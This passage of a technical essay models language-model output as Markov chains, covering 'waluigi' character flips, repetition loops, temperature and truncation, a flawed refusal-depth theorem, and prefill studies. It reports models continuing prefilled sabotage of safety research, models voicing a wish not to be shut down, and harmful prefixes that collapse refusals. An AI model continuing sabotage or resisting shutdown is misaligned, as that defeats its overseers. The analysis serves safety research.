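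Nardo conceded part of the argument in the comments, writing that "the waluigi transitions aren't inevitable". Waluigis are only "approximately-absorbing classes", and a good character can enter another such class first, for example by repeating one word forever. The chance of ending with a waluigi then depends on which class the text reaches first, as it did earlier with harm and the end-of-text token.

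*Remarks* therefore defines an absorbing class as one that the text is unlikely ever to leave. A reader of that post objected that even this definition doesn't justify the toy model. Language models turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives every token a probability above zero, so no state is strictly absorbing and a waluigi can always switch back. Nardo replied that a temperature of zero would make absorption exact. Truncated sampling can too, as the next section explains.

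### The evidence from 2023

Nardo's main evidence was the behaviour of Sydney, as Microsoft internally called the chatbot it added to its Bing search engine in early 2023. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* recounts how Sydney began behaving erratically in a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose of the *New York Times*. Nardo pointed to a list of similar conversations in which the chatbot turned rude or rebellious and never became polite again.

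This is weak evidence for permanence. The list collected examples of bad behaviour, so we can't tell from it how often the chatbot recovered in conversations that nobody shared. The conversations were also short. In the toy model with return, the bad character takes at least 100 harmless steps to disappear, so a user who left after 50 would not see it disappear. A state that lasts for a few thousand steps would have produced the same transcripts as a permanent one.

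Nardo also cited evaluations by Ethan Perez and colleagues, in which models expressed worrying preferences, such as not wanting to be shut down. Many of these tendencies grew with model size and with the amount of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. Nardo argued that RLHF cannot remove a deceptive waluigi, because such a character gives good answers while people are rating it. A commenter replied that RLHF would not strengthen the waluigi either. If two characters give identical answers throughout training, they receive the same ratings, so their relative weights should stay the same. The evaluations also did not record whether a model later returned to its earlier character.

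### What later studies found

To test the one-way claim directly, researchers would wait for a model to produce a revealing act on its own, let it continue for several context windows without outside text, and count the switches in each direction. None of the 2025 and 2026 studies described here does all of this.

Some evidence supports the mixture picture. Berczi, Kim and colleagues, in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, gave Llama 3.3 70B questions and answers containing harmless biographical facts about Adolf Hitler, without naming him. With about six facts in the context, the model identified as Hitler half of the time, and its answers to unrelated questions became less aligned with human values. The share of Hitler answers rose along an S-shaped curve, as it would if each fact added a fixed amount to the log-odds of the character. Contrary evidence, in the form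 of answers typical of an ordinary AI assistant, slowed the shift. It also partly reversed the shift in versions of GPT-4.1 that the researchers had fine-tuned, or trained further, on the Hitler facts. It closed 68% of the gap in alignment when fine-tuning had made two passes through the training data, but only 14% after five passes. A character can thus become harder to dislodge without becoming permanent. The researchers acknowledge, however, that the shifts produced by context alone are largely role-play.

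*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) proves a theorem about the starting weights. It combines characters by multiplying powers of their probabilities instead of averaging the probabilities. If training strengthens a benevolent character enough while keeping the model's overall behaviour nearly unchanged, the weight of at least one opposed character must rise. This supports Nardo's claim that training a luigi also creates a waluigi, but the theorem does not cover what happens over the course of a text.

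The evidence on whether a harmful character can become permanent is mixed. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) argue in *Where is the Mind?* that models have a few stable regions of internal activity that correspond to characters, including an "evil" one. Models fine-tuned on material as different as bad medical advice and extreme sports shift in very similar directions. They also cite a study by Ududec and colleagues, which found it difficult to steer a model back once a conversation had brought it into the "evil" region. That result is consistent with a nearly absorbing region, but it doesn't measure how often a model would leave the region on its own. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, also found stable end states when copies of one model debated each other for 20 turns. However, these end states were styles of discussion that differed from model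 to model, with no sign of a shared harmful character.

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) fitted two-state Markov chains to conversations, measuring how often models moved from refusing to not refusing and back. They tested three open models on two sets of questions that a model should usually refuse. After a refusal, the models refused the next question about 90% of the time. After an answer without a refusal, they did so about 30% of the time. At these rates, a run of refusals lasts about ten answers and a run without them about three, so refusal was the more persistent state. Some of this persistence may be due to the researchers placing similar questions next to each other. Also, an answer without a refusal is not necessarily harmful.

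Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that models moved away from bad characters during long dialogues. They instructed seven models to play fictional characters, including the murderous computer HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, for more than 100 rounds. At first the models complied with harmful requests more often than they did without a role. As the dialogue went on, they refused more of these requests and came to resemble the ordinary assistant, even though they were still under instruction to play the character. However, the dialogues consisted of interview questions or everyday tasks, so they may have contained no act that would rule out a good character.

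The UK AI Security Institute tested something closer to Nardo's scenario in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*. It used one model to generate the beginnings of sabotage attempts, then gave them to other models as their own previous work. If one bad act ruled out the good character, most of these models should have continued the sabotage. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. The models could tell the test scenarios from real use when asked, which may have improved their behaviour. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) also found that models can sometimes recognise that inserted text is not theirs. A model that recognised this would have no reason to treat the sabotage as evidence about its own character.

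The finite-memory argument has another problem in systems that summarise old text instead of dropping it. Models can drift away from their usual assistant character in long chats (covered in a later section), and *ContextEcho* (2026) tested whether summarising reverses this drift. Across 169 summarisations in long coding sessions, the average change was close to zero, whereas inserting a single reminder largely restored the intended manner. The drift concerned tone and identity more than harm, but the result suggests that a summary can preserve a character after the words that revealed it are gone.

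## Repetition loops, temperature and truncated sampling

No study has yet shown that a harmful character is permanent, but language models do get stuck in repetition, and researchers have measured how hard it is for them to get out. Although repetition is mostly a nuisance rather than harmful, it shows what a nearly absorbing region looks like in real text and how much such a region depends on the sampling procedure.

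Greedy decoding, the simplest procedure, always picks the most likely next token, so each window of text has exactly one successor. A window of limited length has finitely many possible contents, so an output that never stops must eventually return to an earlier window. From then on it repeats the same cycle forever.

Under this argument, a loop could take astronomically long to start, but real loops start much sooner. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, ran two small open models, GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, with greedy decoding on 40 prompts. Within 320 tokens, each model had started looping on 37 of the prompts, and the loops were typically about 22 tokens long. GPT-2's window holds 1,024 tokens, so no text had dropped out of it yet, and the finite window can't explain loops this early.

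Ari Holtzman and colleagues drew wide attention to such "degenerate" text in 2020, when they showed that low temperatures and beam search make text generic and repetitive. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured the feedback behind this repetition. They fed a model the same sentence 100 times in a row and recorded the probability of each token in each copy. Over 90% of the tokens were more likely in the second copy than in the first. The probabilities kept rising with further copies, then levelled off. They rose even for strings of random words, but faster for ordinary sentences. Greedy decoding is especially prone to loops because it produces very likely sentences.

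### How temperature changes a path

If the model gives token *i* the probability pᵢ, then at temperature *T* the sampler uses

qᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T).

Sampling at temperature *T* raises the ratio between any two tokens' probabilities to the power 1/*T*. (In the first section, *T* stood for the vocabulary size.) A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and as *T* approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

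Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the harmful one has probability 0.001. At T = 0.5 its probability falls to about 0.000001, and at T = 1.5 it rises to about 0.01. Now suppose that a harmful text needs three such tokens in a row. Its probability is 10⁻⁹ at T = 1, about 10⁻¹⁸ at T = 0.5 and about 10⁻⁶ at T = 1.5. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 therefore makes one rare token a thousand times less likely, but a path of three rare tokens a billion times less likely. A harm rate measured at one temperature says little about the rate at another unless we know how many rare tokens the harmful paths need. (A later section covers lower bounds that Kapoor and colleagues computed at several temperatures.)

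A higher temperature need not mean more harm, because with a real vocabulary it also raises the combined probability of the many unlikely tokens. Suppose the most likely token has probability 0.899, the harmful one 0.001, and 50,000 others share the remaining 0.1 equally. At T = 1.5, the others' combined probability grows from 0.1 to about 0.9, while the harmful token's stays at about 0.001, so the text turns into nonsense before it turns harmful. Real distributions show the same effect less strongly.

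A lower temperature can also increase the risk. If the model starts its answer with a compliant token 60% of the time and a refusing one 40% of the time at T = 1, the chance of compliance rises to 69% at T = 0.5 and to 100% under greedy decoding. But the result depends on how the probability is divided among tokens. If three compliant tokens have 20% each and one refusing token has 40%, greedy decoding always refuses, and a test that used only greedy decoding would miss the 60% of samples at T = 1 that comply.

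### Leaving a loop

The temperature formula can also be used to estimate the chance of leaving a loop. Farid defines the gap Δ as the model's score for the token that continues the loop minus its score for the most likely alternative. This gap equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities at T = 1. At temperature T, the alternative is e^(−Δ/T) times as likely as the loop token. If all other tokens are much less likely than these two and Δ/T is large, this is also roughly the chance of leaving the loop at that step.

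In GPT-2's loops, the median of the smallest gap in each cycle grew from 0.36 in the second cycle to 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. The curves that Farid fitted to the gaps level off at a median of 4.2. If each cycle has one exit, with a gap of 4.2, escape takes on average about 70 cycles at T = 1, 4,400 at T = 0.5 and 1.2 million at T = 0.3.

As in the argument about hazards, whether a model ever leaves a repetition loop depends on a sum, here the sum of its chances of leaving on each cycle. If the gap grew by a fixed amount per cycle, this sum would be finite and some loops would last forever. If the gap levels off, the sum is infinite and the model is certain to escape eventually. A curve that levels off gave the best fit for 21 of 36 GPT-2 loops and 26 of 37 Pythia loops. With ordinary temperature sampling, such loops are nearly absorbing but not closed.

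When Farid sampled 200 tokens at a time from GPT-2, the share of outputs that ended in a loop fell from 68% at T = 0.3 to 27% at T = 0.5. It was no higher than 6% at T = 0.7, and loops disappeared once the temperature reached 0.9. By T = 0.9, however, more than half of the outputs were incoherent by an automatic measure. Farid also tried raising the temperature only when a loop started. At a base temperature of 0.3, this cut the share of outputs ending in an exact loop from 68% to 6%, but 94% of outputs were still repetitive because the repeated text remained in the context.

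Loops became less common as models grew and their training data improved, then returned with reasoning models. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested nine reasoning models on problems from the AIME, a high-school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. Under greedy decoding, the rate of looping ranged from 76% for a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen to 4% for QwQ-32B. In every model, the rate fell as the temperature rose.

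Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, chose 700 tasks that tend to provoke loops, such as long division to hundreds of digits. These are the shares of outputs that looped in four of the open models they tested:

| Model | T = 0.1 | T = 0.6 | T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 92% | 62% | 19% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 62% | 22% | 25% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 53% | 41% | 48% |
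| QwQ-32B | 46% | 30% | 20% |

Duan and colleagues also let the sampler choose from more tokens at higher temperatures, so their results don't isolate the effect of temperature. In two of these models, the rate rose again between temperatures of 0.6 and 1.0. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two closed models from 2025, looped on about 5% of the tasks in thinking mode with their default settings.

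Pipis and colleagues use a small artificial task to show one way a model can fall into a loop. They trained a model on walks through a graph that moved towards a goal with probability 0.7 and returned to the start with probability 0.3. At one junction with five exits, the model could not learn which exit was right, so it divided the 0.7 among all five, giving each about 0.14. Returning to the start was then the most likely single move, so greedy decoding went back and forth between the start and the junction. The arithmetic is the same as for the three compliant openings. Sampling at T = 1 broke the loop, but in a version where the training walks sometimes tried wrong exits, the model's outputs were still 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's. A higher temperature can get a model out of a loop without correcting what it failed to learn.

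### Temperature and convergence

In the window chain, where each state is the text that the model can currently see, the share of time spent in each state settles to a fixed value in the long run, whatever the prompt was. These shares form the stationary distribution. Zekri and colleagues proved that after *n* tokens, the probability of being in any given state differs from its long-run value by at most

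(1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1),

where *K* is the window length and ε is the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in *K* steps. A higher temperature makes the rarest transitions more likely, which raises ε and speeds up convergence. In their toy model with 14 states, the chain converged in about 30 steps at T = 2 and 300 at T = 1. At T = 0.2 it had not converged after a million.

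The bound has no practical use for a real model. With 50,000 tokens and a window of 1,000, there are about 10^4,699 possible full windows, so ε can be at most about 10^-4,699. The bound therefore becomes small only after more than 10^4,699 tokens. This holds even for a sampler that gives every token equal probability, although its window no longer depends on the prompt after 1,000 tokens.

Zekri and colleagues also suggest that a model starts to loop once it reaches its stationary distribution. The measurements above are evidence against this, because a higher temperature speeds up convergence but usually makes loops rarer. A loop is better understood as a failure to converge, in which the chain stays in a tiny part of its state space for a very long time. The stationary distribution gives the long-run share of harmful text, but a chain that mixes slowly could likewise keep producing harmful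 text, or harmless text, for the whole of any real output.

### Truncated sampling and closed regions

Most systems also remove unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the *k* most likely tokens. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability passes a threshold. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the top token's. All three then rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to one.

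Truncation deletes branches from the prefix tree. If every path to a harmful text includes at least one deleted token, the chance of reaching that text is exactly zero, however many answers a user samples. But rescaling makes the remaining tokens more likely, including harmful ones. Suppose a harmful token has probability 0.4, a safe one has 0.35, and many rare safe tokens share the other 0.25. If truncation removes the rare tokens, the probability of the harmful token rises to 0.53.

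Truncation can also remove the end-of-text token and so prevent text from ever ending. In *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) constructed a model that always ranks this token last but gives it at least a fixed positive probability. Text sampled from the model's full distribution is certain to end, but it never ends if the sampler removes even the single least likely token at each step.

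Welleck and colleagues also tested trained models for the problem. With greedy decoding, 38% of outputs from a version of GPT-2 had not ended after 500 tokens. In smaller recurrent networks, nucleus sampling with a very low threshold of 0.2 left about 0.1% of outputs unfinished after 1,500 tokens, while sampling from the full distribution left none. They proposed always keeping the end-of-text token among the candidates, which guarantees that the text ends, though it may loop first.

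*When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) applies the same idea to loops, calling a step of a loop locked if the sampler can only pick the token that continues the loop. Changing the temperature alone never locks a step, because every token keeps some probability. At T = 1, top-p with a threshold of 0.9 locks a step once the loop token has a probability of at least 0.9. Min-p with a fraction β locks it once the loop token's log-probability exceeds that of the next most likely token by more than ln(1/β), which is 2.3 for β = 0.1.

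The fitted gaps in Farid's GPT-2 loops level off at a median of 4.2, so min-p with β = 0.1 would typically lock them completely at T = 1. Once copies of the repeated phrase fill the window, the model cycles through the same few inputs and the loop can never end. Zekri and colleagues' proof that the window chain has no absorbing region doesn't apply, because it requires every token to have a positive probability.

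The order of the two operations also matters. If the software applies the temperature before min-p, the gap has to exceed T × ln(1/β) for a step to be locked. At T = 2 that is 4.6, so a loop with a gap of 4.2 would be open again. If the software truncates first, temperature has no effect on which steps are locked. By default, llama.cpp truncates first and Hugging Face's transformers library applies the temperature first.

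The effect of a temperature setting therefore depends heavily on the truncation rule. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026), coding agents based on Qwen3.5 fixed none of the software bugs in a standard benchmark at T = 2 when they used top-p or top-k. With top-nσ, which keeps tokens whose scores lie within a set number of standard deviations of the best score, they fixed 46% to 62%. Raising the temperature rescales all the scores together, so it doesn't change which tokens top-nσ keeps.

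In the same way, truncation could in principle make a region of harmful text impossible to leave. This is much harder to check than it is for a loop, where there is only one path to follow. For harmful text that keeps changing, truncation would have to remove every exit from every harmful prefix the sampler can still reach. Nobody has shown this for a real model.

### Settings that need a larger state

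Some common features require more information in the state. For example, a repetition penalty lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. The prefix chain stays exact because the prefix contains all of these tokens, but the window chain becomes inexact if the penalty also counts tokens that have left the window.

Because beam search compares several partial outputs, the state must include all of them and their scores. If the temperature changes according to a fixed schedule or in response to the text so far, the state can still be just the prefix. If a user changes the temperature by hand, the state must also include the current setting, and the Markov model needs a rule for how users change it.

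In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens, and the main model accepts or rejects them. With the standard acceptance rule, the output has exactly the same distribution as if the main model had generated it alone, so the chain over finished text is unchanged. Some systems accept drafts more loosely to save time, which changes the transition probabilities.

### Refusals at different temperatures

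Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how temperature affects refusals. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered 876 harmful requests at four temperatures, with five random seeds at each and no truncation. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged whether each answer refused, partly complied or fully complied. Across all 20 settings, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of requests, depending on the model. These are the shares of requests for which the label changed between seeds at the same temperature:

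| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

At T = 0 the sampler makes no random draw, so the labels should never change. But Llama gave five identical answers to only 73% of requests, and Qwen 2.5 to only 18%. Larsen attributes this to small rounding differences on the graphics processors, which can change which of two nearly equal tokens ranks first. The judge was also inconsistent, giving mixed labels to five identical greedy answers for 9 of 154 such requests with Qwen 2.5 and 1 of 643 with Llama. A second judge agreed with it on 89% of the answers that both labelled. When Larsen counted only the answers on which they agreed, the share of requests with changing labels fell from 26.8%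 to 17.5%.

The labels changed more often at higher temperatures, but the average rate of full compliance was lowest at T = 1.0 (3.0%). Larsen suggests that some answers at this temperature were too incoherent to be helpful. Another possible reason is that sampling sometimes produces a refusal even when the model's most likely answer is compliant, whereas greedy decoding would comply every time. One could tell these explanations apart by checking whether the drop comes mainly from requests that the models consistently answered at T = 0.

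Much of the instability occurred on requests where the harm is debatable. For 89% of requests involving copyright, fewer than 16 of Llama's 20 answers shared the most common label. This was true of none of the 15 requests about self-harm.

Larsen recommends taking more samples at higher temperatures. For Llama, a single answer matched the majority label of five seeds 98.7% of the time at T = 0 and 90.3% at T = 1.0. The majority label can still understate the risk, because a request that gets a harmful answer 30% of the time will usually count as refused. Even if each answer has a 5% chance of being harmful, a user who asks 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

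## A theorem that treats refusal as an absorbing state

Like the end of a text, refusal could be a harmless absorbing state. If a model that started to refuse always kept refusing, every text that reached a refusal would be safe from then on. Kao and colleagues try to prove that safety training can produce this behaviour. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that current safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. Kao and colleagues ask how much deeper it should go. The final version of their paper, *Safety Depth in Large Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025), defines safety depth as a chosen position in the output at which the model refuses.

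The paper calls a model safe if its hitting probability for the harmful states is below some small number ε. It assumes that refusal is absorbing, but relaxes this to "δ-absorbing" because no real model refuses with complete certainty. A refusal state is δ-absorbing if, at each step, the chain stays in it with probability at least 1 − δ and moves to any particular other state with probability at most δ. The paper's main claimed theorem is that repeated fine-tuning makes refusal states δ-absorbing.

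### The theorem and its two-state example

The first version of the paper describes fine-tuning as a correction to the table of transition probabilities. If Q₀ is the table before training, the table at training step *t* is

Q_t = Q₀ + αγ^t B.

Here α is a learning rate, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later corrections smaller. The matrix *B* gives the direction of the correction. It is positive for staying in a refusal state and negative for leaving one. According to the theorem, the refusal states become δ-absorbing once α is large enough and the number of steps *T* satisfies

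T > log(δ(1 − γ)) / log γ − 1.

The simplest example has one refusal state and one other state. Before training, the chain stays in refusal with probability 0.7 and leaves with probability 0.3. With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives T > 64.6, so 65 steps should be enough to bring the chance of leaving below 1%.

The definition of Q_t doesn't produce this result. Because γ^t shrinks towards zero, the correction fades and the table returns to where it started. The proof instead adds up the corrections from all the steps so far, which is a different rule. If *B* has entries of 1 and −1 and no transition probability is above 0.7, the theorem requires α to exceed 0.07. With α = 0.071, the rules give these results after 65 steps:

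| Rule | Staying in refusal | Leaving refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Definition: only the latest correction counts | 0.7001 | 0.2999 |
| Proof: all corrections add up | 1.41 | −0.41 |
| Proof, then negative values set to 0 and the row rescaled | 1 | 0 |

The values in the second row are not probabilities. An appendix acknowledges that the sums can fall outside the range from 0 to 1 and adds the rescaling in the third row. The main calculation in the proof avoids the problem by choosing α so that the sum approaches 1. In this example that means α = 0.03, which the theorem's own condition excludes.

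With accumulated corrections and rescaling, the conclusion is correct, but the 65 steps then have little to do with refusal. They measure how long the sum 1 + γ + γ² + … takes to get close to its limit, whereas the chance of leaving refusal reaches zero after six corrections.

The conclusion also follows almost directly from the assumptions. Under the conditions on *B*, every training step makes staying in refusal more likely and leaving it less likely. The condition on α makes the total correction larger than any chance of leaving. The theorem assumes that fine-tuning has this effect, including on requests that the training data didn't cover, but this is what one would want to establish.

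Real fine-tuning changes a network's weights rather than the entries of a transition table. Kao and colleagues defend this simplification with neural tangent kernel theory, which describes how extremely wide networks respond almost linearly to training. They also note that the rows of the table all depend on the same weights, so they cannot be adjusted independently. A correction that strengthens one refusal may therefore weaken another.

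The update rule matters even in the two-state example. If we apply the same corrections to the model's scores before the softmax function, instead of to the probabilities, the chance of leaving refusal falls from 30% and levels off at about 9%, so more training steps would never bring it below 1%.

It is also unclear what a refusal state is. The prefix chain never stays in a state, and the window chain can stay in a full window only if every token in the window is the same. A 0.7 chance of staying in refusal therefore makes sense only for a coarse state, and coarse states usually don't form a Markov chain.

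### Permanent refusal and the chance of harm

Even if the theorem held exactly as stated, it would not make a model safe by the paper's definition, which uses a hitting probability over the whole text, because δ limits only the chance of leaving refusal at one step. With δ = 0.01, the chance of leaving refusal within 100 steps can be as high as 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. LeCun's argument uses the same arithmetic. The appendix nevertheless treats the total probability of harm as roughly proportional to δ, without mentioning the length of the text.

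A permanent refusal also helps only if the model reaches it. Kao and colleagues give a second example that shows how badly this can go. It has a refusal state *r* and two other states, s₁ and s₂. They apply three corrections with α = 0.081 and rescale each row after every correction:

| From | To *r* | To s₁ | To s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* | 0.6 → 1 | 0.2 → 0 | 0.2 → 0 |
| s₁ | 0.1 → 0 | 0.8 → 1 | 0.1 → 0 |
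| s₂ | 0.2 → 0 | 0.3 → 0.12 | 0.5 → 0.88 |

Refusal is now absorbing, as the theorem implies, but so is s₁. Suppose s₁ is harmful and the text starts in s₂. Before training, the chance of reaching harm before a refusal was 0.3/(0.2 + 0.3), or 60%. After training it is 100%, because the corrections have removed every path from s₂ to refusal. Kao and colleagues note that other states become absorbing, warn that this may make the model less useful, and recommend stopping this kind of training as early as possible. It is also a safety problem, because a chain with an absorbing refusal state can still be certain to reach harm from some starting states.

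They intended this example to show the benefit of "cyclic" training, in which permuting the states changes the correction matrix from step to step. Three steps were enough here, compared with 65 in the first example. However, the matrix *B* has 1 on its diagonal and −1 everywhere else, and permuting the states leaves it unchanged, so three ordinary corrections would have had the same effect. The general formula that follows the example still requires about 65 steps for these values of γ and δ.

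The result on the best depth has a further gap. Kao and colleagues number the refusal states, use the same symbol for a state and a depth, and define the best depth as the highest-numbered state that meets the condition on α. They then say that every lower-numbered state also meets it. This would be true if the condition became stricter with depth, but they don't derive that. If the first refusal state needs α above 0.08 and the second needs only 0.05, then at α = 0.06 the formula gives a depth of two even though the first state fails the condition. Even if the condition did become stricter with depth, the formula would give the greatest depth that a given amount of training can reach, which is not necessarily the depth at which a model causes the least harm.

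The abstract of the NeurIPS version mentions no correction to the proof or the update rule. It still describes the work as "the first theoretical result on identifying the optimal safety depth".

### What the experiments tested

The paper's first experiment simulates a chain with four states, one of them refusal. Kao and colleagues applied corrections of size 0.1 fifty times, and the chance of leaving refusal fell from about 0.75 to below 0.01. They set γ to 1, so the corrections did not shrink, although the theorem requires γ below 1. Adding 0.1 to the chance of staying and rescaling the row divides the chance of leaving by 1.1 each time. Fifty such steps would give this result, since 0.75/1.1⁵⁰ is about 0.006. The simulation shows that the update rule does what its formula implies, but it involves no language model.

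The other experiments did use language models: Gemma 2B, Phi-2 and Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The training data consisted of 100 harmful instructions, with harmful answers written by a model that had no safety training. Kao and colleagues inserted the words "I cannot" into these answers in three ways. "Shallow" training put them at the start, "deep" training put them at the seventh position, and "cyclic" training repeated them at regular intervals throughout the answer. They then tested the models on 330 other harmful instructions in 11 categories. A judge, Llama 3.2 1B, scored the safety of each answer from 0 to 1. These are the mean scores:

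| Model | No safety fine-tuning | Shallow | Deep | Cyclic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Phi-2 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.62 |

Cyclic training had the highest score in every category for all three models. According to its abstract, *Safety Depth in Large Language Models* extends the test to six models and again finds that cyclic training improves safety scores.

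This consistency suggests that the training method has a real effect on the scores, but it is less clear that the answers became safer. The judge has only about a billion parameters, and Kao and colleagues don't compare its scores with human ratings. A model trained on harmful answers interrupted by "I cannot" may learn to write harmful answers with the same interruptions. A small judge could score such an answer as safer because of the refusal phrases, even if a reader could still follow the instructions between them. Checking whether the text is usable without those phrases would settle this.

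Cyclic answers also contain more refusal phrases than the other two kinds, which have one each. The improvement could come from the number of phrases rather than their regular spacing. A fair comparison would use answers with the same number of phrases at random positions. It would also include harmless requests, since a model that writes "I cannot" every few words would score well on harmful requests but be useless for everything else. Kao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test usefulness thoroughly.

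The theorem predicts how often a refusing model stops refusing and how this changes with each round of training, which none of these scores measures. Researchers could measure this rate by labelling each sentence of many answers after every round and counting the moves out of refusal. Simhi and colleagues counted similar moves between successive answers in a conversation. An average safety score can rise because the model refuses more often at the start, leaves refusal less often or gives vaguer harmful answers, and only the second change would support the theorem.

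### Combining several models

Kao and colleagues also claim that a larger ensemble (a group of models used together) can make up for shallower safety training in each model. Suppose each of *W* models gives a harmful answer with probability *p*, and the ensemble's risk should be at most ε. They consider three ways of combining the models.

If the ensemble fails whenever any of its models does, *p* must be at most ε/W. Adding models then makes the requirement stricter, so this rule offers no compensation for weak training. If the ensemble averages harmfulness scores and fails when the average exceeds a threshold τ, it is enough for *p* to be at most ετ, however many models there are. Only majority voting clearly rewards size, with the requirement

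p ≤ 1/2 − √(ln(1/ε) / 2W).

For ε = 10%, this allows each of five models a risk of 2%, and each of 25 models a risk of 28%. With γ = 0.9, the paper's formula gives 58 training steps per model for the group of five and 33 for the group of 25. The 2% limit is very cautious, since an exact calculation shows that five independent models could each have a risk of almost 25%.

These figures rely on the models failing independently. Suppose instead that 20% of requests are hard ones, on which every model gives a harmful answer 90% of the time, while on the others each model does so 5% of the time. Each model's overall risk is then 22%. The chance that a majority gives a harmful answer is:

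| Number of models | If failures were independent | With shared hard requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 22% |
| 5 | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| 25 | 0.1% | 20.0% |

When the same requests are hard for all the models, adding voters makes the outcome on each request more certain, but the vote still goes wrong on the hard ones. Models trained on the same 100 instructions and the same refusal phrase are likely to share many weaknesses. An attacker would also look for requests on which most of them fail.

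The paper's tests of ensembles don't address this. In a simulation, Kao and colleagues trained five chains until each had at most a 2% chance of leaving refusal. They then reported that the maximum, mean and median all stayed below 10%, which the training had already guaranteed.

In a test with real models, three shallow models together scored about 0.9 to 1.0, well above a single Qwen model with deep training. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier average of 0.42 to 0.45 for shallow models. Averaging several scores doesn't change their mean, so some other difference between the two tests must explain most of the increase. Measuring how much voting helps would require counting how often most of the models fail on the same request, ideally using models from different developers and requests written to defeat the whole group.

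## Do models return to safe text after a harmful start?

Kao and colleagues built on a finding by Qi and colleagues, who compared models before and after safety training. Qi and colleagues paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token predictions of the safety-trained model and those of the original at each position in an answer. For both Llama 2 and Gemma, the divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later on. Safety training had done little to change how the models continued a harmful answer after those tokens.

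Suppose the first token of a harmful answer has probability 0.5, the rest has probability 0.9 given that token, and safety training lowers only the first probability, to 0.001. The probability of the whole answer falls from 45% to 0.09%, but if the model does produce the first token, it still completes the harmful answer 90% of the time.

Qi and colleagues gave Llama 2 the beginning of a harmful answer and let it continue. Without such a start, the model gave no harmful answers to these requests. It continued harmfully in 42% of cases after five harmful tokens and in 57% after 40. Harmful text was therefore persistent but far from absorbing, since the model still returned to safe text in 43% of cases after 40 harmful tokens.

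Refusals persist too, even without safety training. The original Llama 2 model answered 69% of the requests harmfully, but only 2% when its answer had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". With the shorter opening "I cannot", the figure was 16%. Much of the persistence that the previous section's theorem attributes to fine-tuning may therefore come from ordinary text, in which people who start to refuse usually continue.

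This may also explain why safety training is shallow. According to *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026), the later tokens of a refusal follow so naturally from the earlier ones that the model learns little from them. Qi and colleagues add that people rarely write examples of answers that start harmfully and then refuse. Reinforcement learning doesn't make up for the missing examples, because a model that almost always opens with a refusal produces almost no harmful openings for training to penalise.

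### Training a model to turn back

To supply the missing examples, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half of the time the refusal came immediately, and otherwise it followed the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. After fine-tuning, the model continued harmfully in only 2.8% of cases when its answer began with five harmful tokens, and in 4.5% when it began with 40. Its score on a test of general helpfulness fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

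Those tests stayed within the depths covered by the training. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested much greater depths, using harmful answers that averaged more than 3,500 tokens. They cut each answer at a chosen depth, let a model continue, and looked for a refusal phrase in the next 50 tokens. In several models, a harmful start of 25 tokens reduced refusals from nearly 100% to below 10%. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after 100 harmful tokens.

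A version of Gemma 2 with recovery training refused about 90% of the time after 100 harmful tokens. After 500 tokens, it refused 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the set of requests, while ordinary Gemma 2 refused at most 1.3% of the time. On one of these sets, the rates were 58.1% with recovery training and 0.4% without it. If the chance of refusing were the same at every token, these rates would mean that harmful text lasts another 58 tokens on average with the training and about 12,500 without it. The estimate of 12,500 is rough because it is based on very few refusals, but most answers are much shorter than that, so the harmful region is nearly absorbing for ordinary Gemma 2.

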